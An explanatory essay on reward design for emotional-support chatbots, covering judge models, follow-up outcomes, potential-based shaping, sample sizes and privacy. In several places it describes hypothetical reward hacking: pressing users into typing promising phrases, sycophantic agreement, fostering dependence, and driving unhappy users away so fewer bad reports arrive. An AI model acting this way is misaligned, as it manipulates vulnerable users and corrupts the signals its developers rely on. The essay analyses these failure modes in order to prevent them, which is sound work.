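*TherapyGym* (2026) describes training with a reward of this type. A model talked to simulated patients and earned rewards for safety and for skills on a scale used to assess cognitive therapists. Skill scores from human raters rose from 0.15 to 0.57, almost exactly as much as the judge model's scores, and the safety violations the raters found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The model had therefore learned more than how to score well with the judge model. Because the patients were simulated, we don't know whether real patients would get better,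 and Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers still have to check such behaviours against outcomes that matter.

A more expensive reward uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how the person will be doing later. The company can then reward a reply as soon as the predicted outcome improves, without waiting weeks to measure it.

The most demanding method compares whole conversations by their results, preferring those that left people with less regret or more clarity. The company doesn't have to work out which reply helped, but it has to wait for the results, and it can't test both conversations on the same person. If one man makes up with his sister and another doesn't, the difference may come from the sisters rather than the conversations.

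*RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome of a user's decision instead of waiting for it. A person or a language model sees the simulated outcome before rating the chatbot's advice. This suits decisions whose outcomes follow from known facts, such as whether to buy a product when the buyer needs a particular feature. It suits family quarrels less well, because the simulator would have to make up how a relative responds.

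Chat logs can't replace follow-ups either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that some people immediately regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. Signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's guidance appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. The study treats this as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

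### Potential-based shaping

Anderson and colleagues suggest adding predictions to the reward through potential-based shaping, a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The potential, written Φ, is a number for how promising the situation looks, and here it would be the predicted outcome. At each step, the model receives

shaped reward = actual reward + γ × Φ(after) − Φ(before)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that γ is 1, the only actual reward is a follow-up score two weeks later, and Φ is 0 once that score is in. Before the chatbot replies to the man, the predicted score is 0.50. It falls to 0.45 after the agreeing reply and rises to 0.60 after the questioning one. The questioning reply therefore earns 0.10 straight away, and the agreeing one loses 0.05.

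Now suppose that the predictor was wrong. The man who heard agreement scores 0.70 at follow-up, and the man who got the question scores 0.40. The totals are:

- agreeing reply: (0.45 − 0.50) + (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.20
- questioning reply: (0.60 − 0.50) + (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.10

The prediction made after the reply cancels out, so the total reward is the real score minus the starting prediction of 0.50. Both replies have the same starting prediction, so shaping can't change which one is better. It only gives the model earlier feedback, which the follow-up corrects when it is wrong.

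This guarantee depends on the follow-up taking place. If the company skips it and treats the last prediction as the result, training rewards the prediction itself, and the questioning reply scores 0.15 higher whatever happened to the man.

The formula also works equally well for any goal. Shaping would help the model reach a high final score faster whether that score measured low regret, a mended relationship, a lower PHQ-9 score or the hours the man spends in the app. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping helps assign credit to replies, but someone still has to choose the objective.

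### How many follow-ups a comparison needs

Follow-up scores are noisy, so a comparison needs many people. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed to detect a difference of d standard deviations is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a difference of 0.1, this comes to about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require four times as many.

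A large company could easily afford to compare two models this way. At £1 per five-minute questionnaire, 3,140 responses would cost about £3,140. If 70% of people replied, the company would have to invite about 4,500.

Surveying people beforehand as well reduces the number of people needed. In the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice, wellbeing answers before and after correlated at 0.89 or more. Adjusting for answers that stable would reduce the number to about 330 per group. But such a stable score may barely change after a conversation, so the difference to detect could be much smaller than 0.1.

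Labelling single replies is far harder. If the better of two replies raises follow-up scores by 0.1 standard deviations on average, a person who received it will score higher than a person who received the worse one about 53% of the time. Labels based on comparing two people's scores would therefore be barely better than chance.

Training can work with noisy labels if there are enough of them and the errors are random. From several hundred thousand follow-ups, a model might learn that asking about the other person tends to help. But unless the company varied the replies at random, the model might only have learned that calmer people are asked more questions.

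Follow-ups may be more useful for testing a reward based on single replies than for replacing it. A company could train one model with an endorsement penalty and one without, randomly assign about 1,570 users to each, and ask them two weeks later what they did and whether they regret it. If the penalty reduced regret, the company would have a reason to keep using it.

### Why a good predictor can fail in training

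A company might instead train a model on thousands of follow-ups to predict the outcome of each new conversation. The predictions may be accurate until the company uses them as rewards to train another model.

Part of the problem is selection. Suppose that the true effects of different replies vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the share of a reply's predicted advantage that is real is

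0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 10%

A reply predicted to be 0.5 above average would really be about 0.05 above it. Training favours the replies with the highest predictions, and most of those predictions are high because of chance errors.

Training also produces replies unlike any in the predictor's training data. In past conversations, people who wrote "I'll ring her tomorrow" may have later mended their quarrels. A model trained to maximize the predicted outcome could learn to press a user until he types those words. He might type them just to end the chat, but the predicted outcome would still be excellent.

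A predictor's high accuracy before training gives little protection against rewarding the wrong behavior. Han and colleagues tested Meta's predictor of hearts on ten chatbots that they hadn't trained to earn hearts, and its average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. After training, real hearts did increase, as predicted, but a heart had become a weaker sign of a good conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't improve a chat.

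The team could see this quickly because hearts arrive within seconds. A company using a predictor of wellbeing a month later might not find out until the month was over. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict.

As with judge models, a predictor that ranks whole chatbots well may still be poor at judging single conversations. PRISM-X had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the four chatbots. Across all participants, its results correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.98 to 0.99). But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

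To limit these failures, a company can keep collecting real follow-ups for each new version and retrain the predictor on them. It can also keep one outcome out of training and use it to test the model.

### A combined reward in numbers

Anderson and colleagues favour using several objectives at once, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. An example with invented numbers shows what this could change.

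Both replies to the man get scores from 0 to 1. Endorsement is the Endorse score divided by 4, using the rough scores of 1.67 and 0 that the two replies would get under Chi and colleagues' rubric. The follow-up score, two weeks later, combines how well he understands the quarrel with how little he regrets what he did. The full reward is

reward = mood − 0.5 × endorsement + follow-up

| | Agreeing reply | Questioning reply |
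|---|---|---|
| Mood after the chat | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Endorsement | 0.42 | 0 |
| Follow-up | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reward from mood alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mood with the endorsement penalty | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Full reward | 0.99 | 1.30 |

The penalty reverses the ranking, and the follow-up widens the gap. If the penalty weight had been below about 0.24, the agreeing reply would have stayed ahead until the company added the follow-up. The formula does not determine what the weight should be.

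This reward doesn't stop a model from encouraging users to depend on it. In a third reply, the chatbot could ask the same question and add that it had missed him all day. If that raised his mood to 0.85 and left the other scores unchanged, the reply's reward would be 1.45, the highest of the three.

A cap on dependence would deal with this. The company could reject any version of the model whose users average more than 0.30 on a dependence questionnaire after a month, whatever its reward. If users of the version that misses people average 0.45 and users of the questioning version average 0.20, only the questioning version would pass. A penalty would be weaker, because a large enough gain in mood could outweigh it. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for their goodbye problem, which would let training increase hearts only while the model's helpfulness score stayed high.

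Dependence builds up over many conversations, so the cap on it has to apply to each version of the model. A judge model could give earlier warning by looking for signs of reliance in the chats, as *Who's in Charge?* did with a scale from none to severe.

#### How the new reward fails

Now change one fact. The sister has texted the man that she cancelled to punish him. One reply tells him that this was cruel and that he has every right to be angry. It agrees strongly about blame, which gives it an endorsement score of 0.33. Another reply suggests that she may not have meant it. He likes the second reply less and is slightly worse off two weeks later:

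- agreeing reply: 0.80 − 0.17 + 0.60 = 1.23
- doubting reply: 0.70 − 0 + 0.55 = 1.25

The doubting reply gets the higher reward even though it is worse for him on both measures. A model trained on many such cases would learn to question people who are right, including people describing abuse.

A cap on users' average dependence can push a model towards coldness. Suppose the cap is 0.30. A warm version earns a reward of 1.30 and its users average 0.31 on dependence, while a curt version earns 0.95 and its users average 0.10. The cap would rule out the warm version for an excess of 0.01, which could easily be survey noise. The curt version's average may also be low because the loneliest users stopped using it.

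Each failure has a partial remedy. The company could penalise guesses about other people's motives but not agreement about blame, though the judge model would still have only one side of the story. It could also set a minimum Soothe score, which raters agree on more than they do on endorsement, but a model might reach it by using the same sentence of sympathy every time.

People would also need to read samples of the highest-scoring replies before each release. OpenAI's expert testers were doing something similar when they noticed that the new GPT-4o felt wrong.

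### Paternalism and people who only want comfort

Training a model to do what is good for people, rather than what they like, requires someone to decide what is good for them. To address this objection, Anderson and colleagues would make the mode optional and let users choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what users ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it or switch roles.

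They concede that labels and default settings can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit both. They don't discuss another drawback of offering a choice of roles, which is that the people who would gain most from a challenge may be the least likely to choose one. The man who is certain his sister acted out of spite, for example, has little reason to pick the coach.

Some critics think instructions and menus would be enough, without new rewards. Chi and colleagues provide some support for this view, since they reduced endorsement just by telling a model to answer as a therapist. Anderson and colleagues reply that if training still rewards approval, it will keep working against the instructions.

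Other people want only comfort, and they may be right to. Someone whose father died this morning doesn't need another perspective. An endorsement penalty still allows comfort, because saying "I'm so sorry, of course you can't sleep" doesn't endorse anyone's account of events. The follow-up score is riskier, since it could teach a model to offer a lesson whenever someone is sad. One safeguard would be to ask people at follow-up whether they got the kind of help they wanted, and to let conversations that only offered comfort receive the full score.

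Rewards that weight criteria differently depending on the conversation might also help. In CARE, Huang and colleagues gave the model that writes the rubrics a bonus when its rubric weights matched the mix of strategies in replies that people had preferred. If people preferred a reply that mostly comforted, the rubric was supposed to give comfort the most weight. This makes the reward more responsive to what people want, but it also makes the reward depend on approval again.

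Anderson and colleagues suggest that if someone repeatedly seeks the same reassurance, the chatbot could slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether they would like it to play a different role, without having to refuse.

### Privacy and missing answers

Follow-ups would give companies sensitive information about users' health and relationships, and about people who never agreed to take part, such as a user's sister. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little as possible. For example, a company could store three numbers and no text. They add that companies already train on engagement and approval, which may also affect people's lives, and that no one checks how.

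People seem more comfortable when a company asks them openly. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation based on their stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them, for instance from their chat history. The question was about personalising a chatbot, so the scores are only indirect evidence about follow-ups on a family quarrel.

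Making follow-ups optional would also worsen the dropout problem that affected the trials of therapy chatbots. If a chatbot helped 500 of 1,000 users, and 60% of those it helped answered the survey but only 30% of the others did, the company would receive 300 good reports and 150 bad ones. It would conclude that the chatbot helps two-thirds of users, when it actually helps half.

A model can exploit this bias in training. A version that drives its unhappy users away would get fewer bad reports and a higher reward. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. They reply that the existing signals are worse, but that doesn't remove the bias.

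If the company assigns users to versions at random, it can check whether one version gets fewer answers than another and, if so, distrust that version's score. It could also pay a random sample of the people who didn't answer to complete the survey. Ordinary users would probably answer far less often than participants in the UK advice trial did, and those in the worst state may be the hardest to reach, even if paid.
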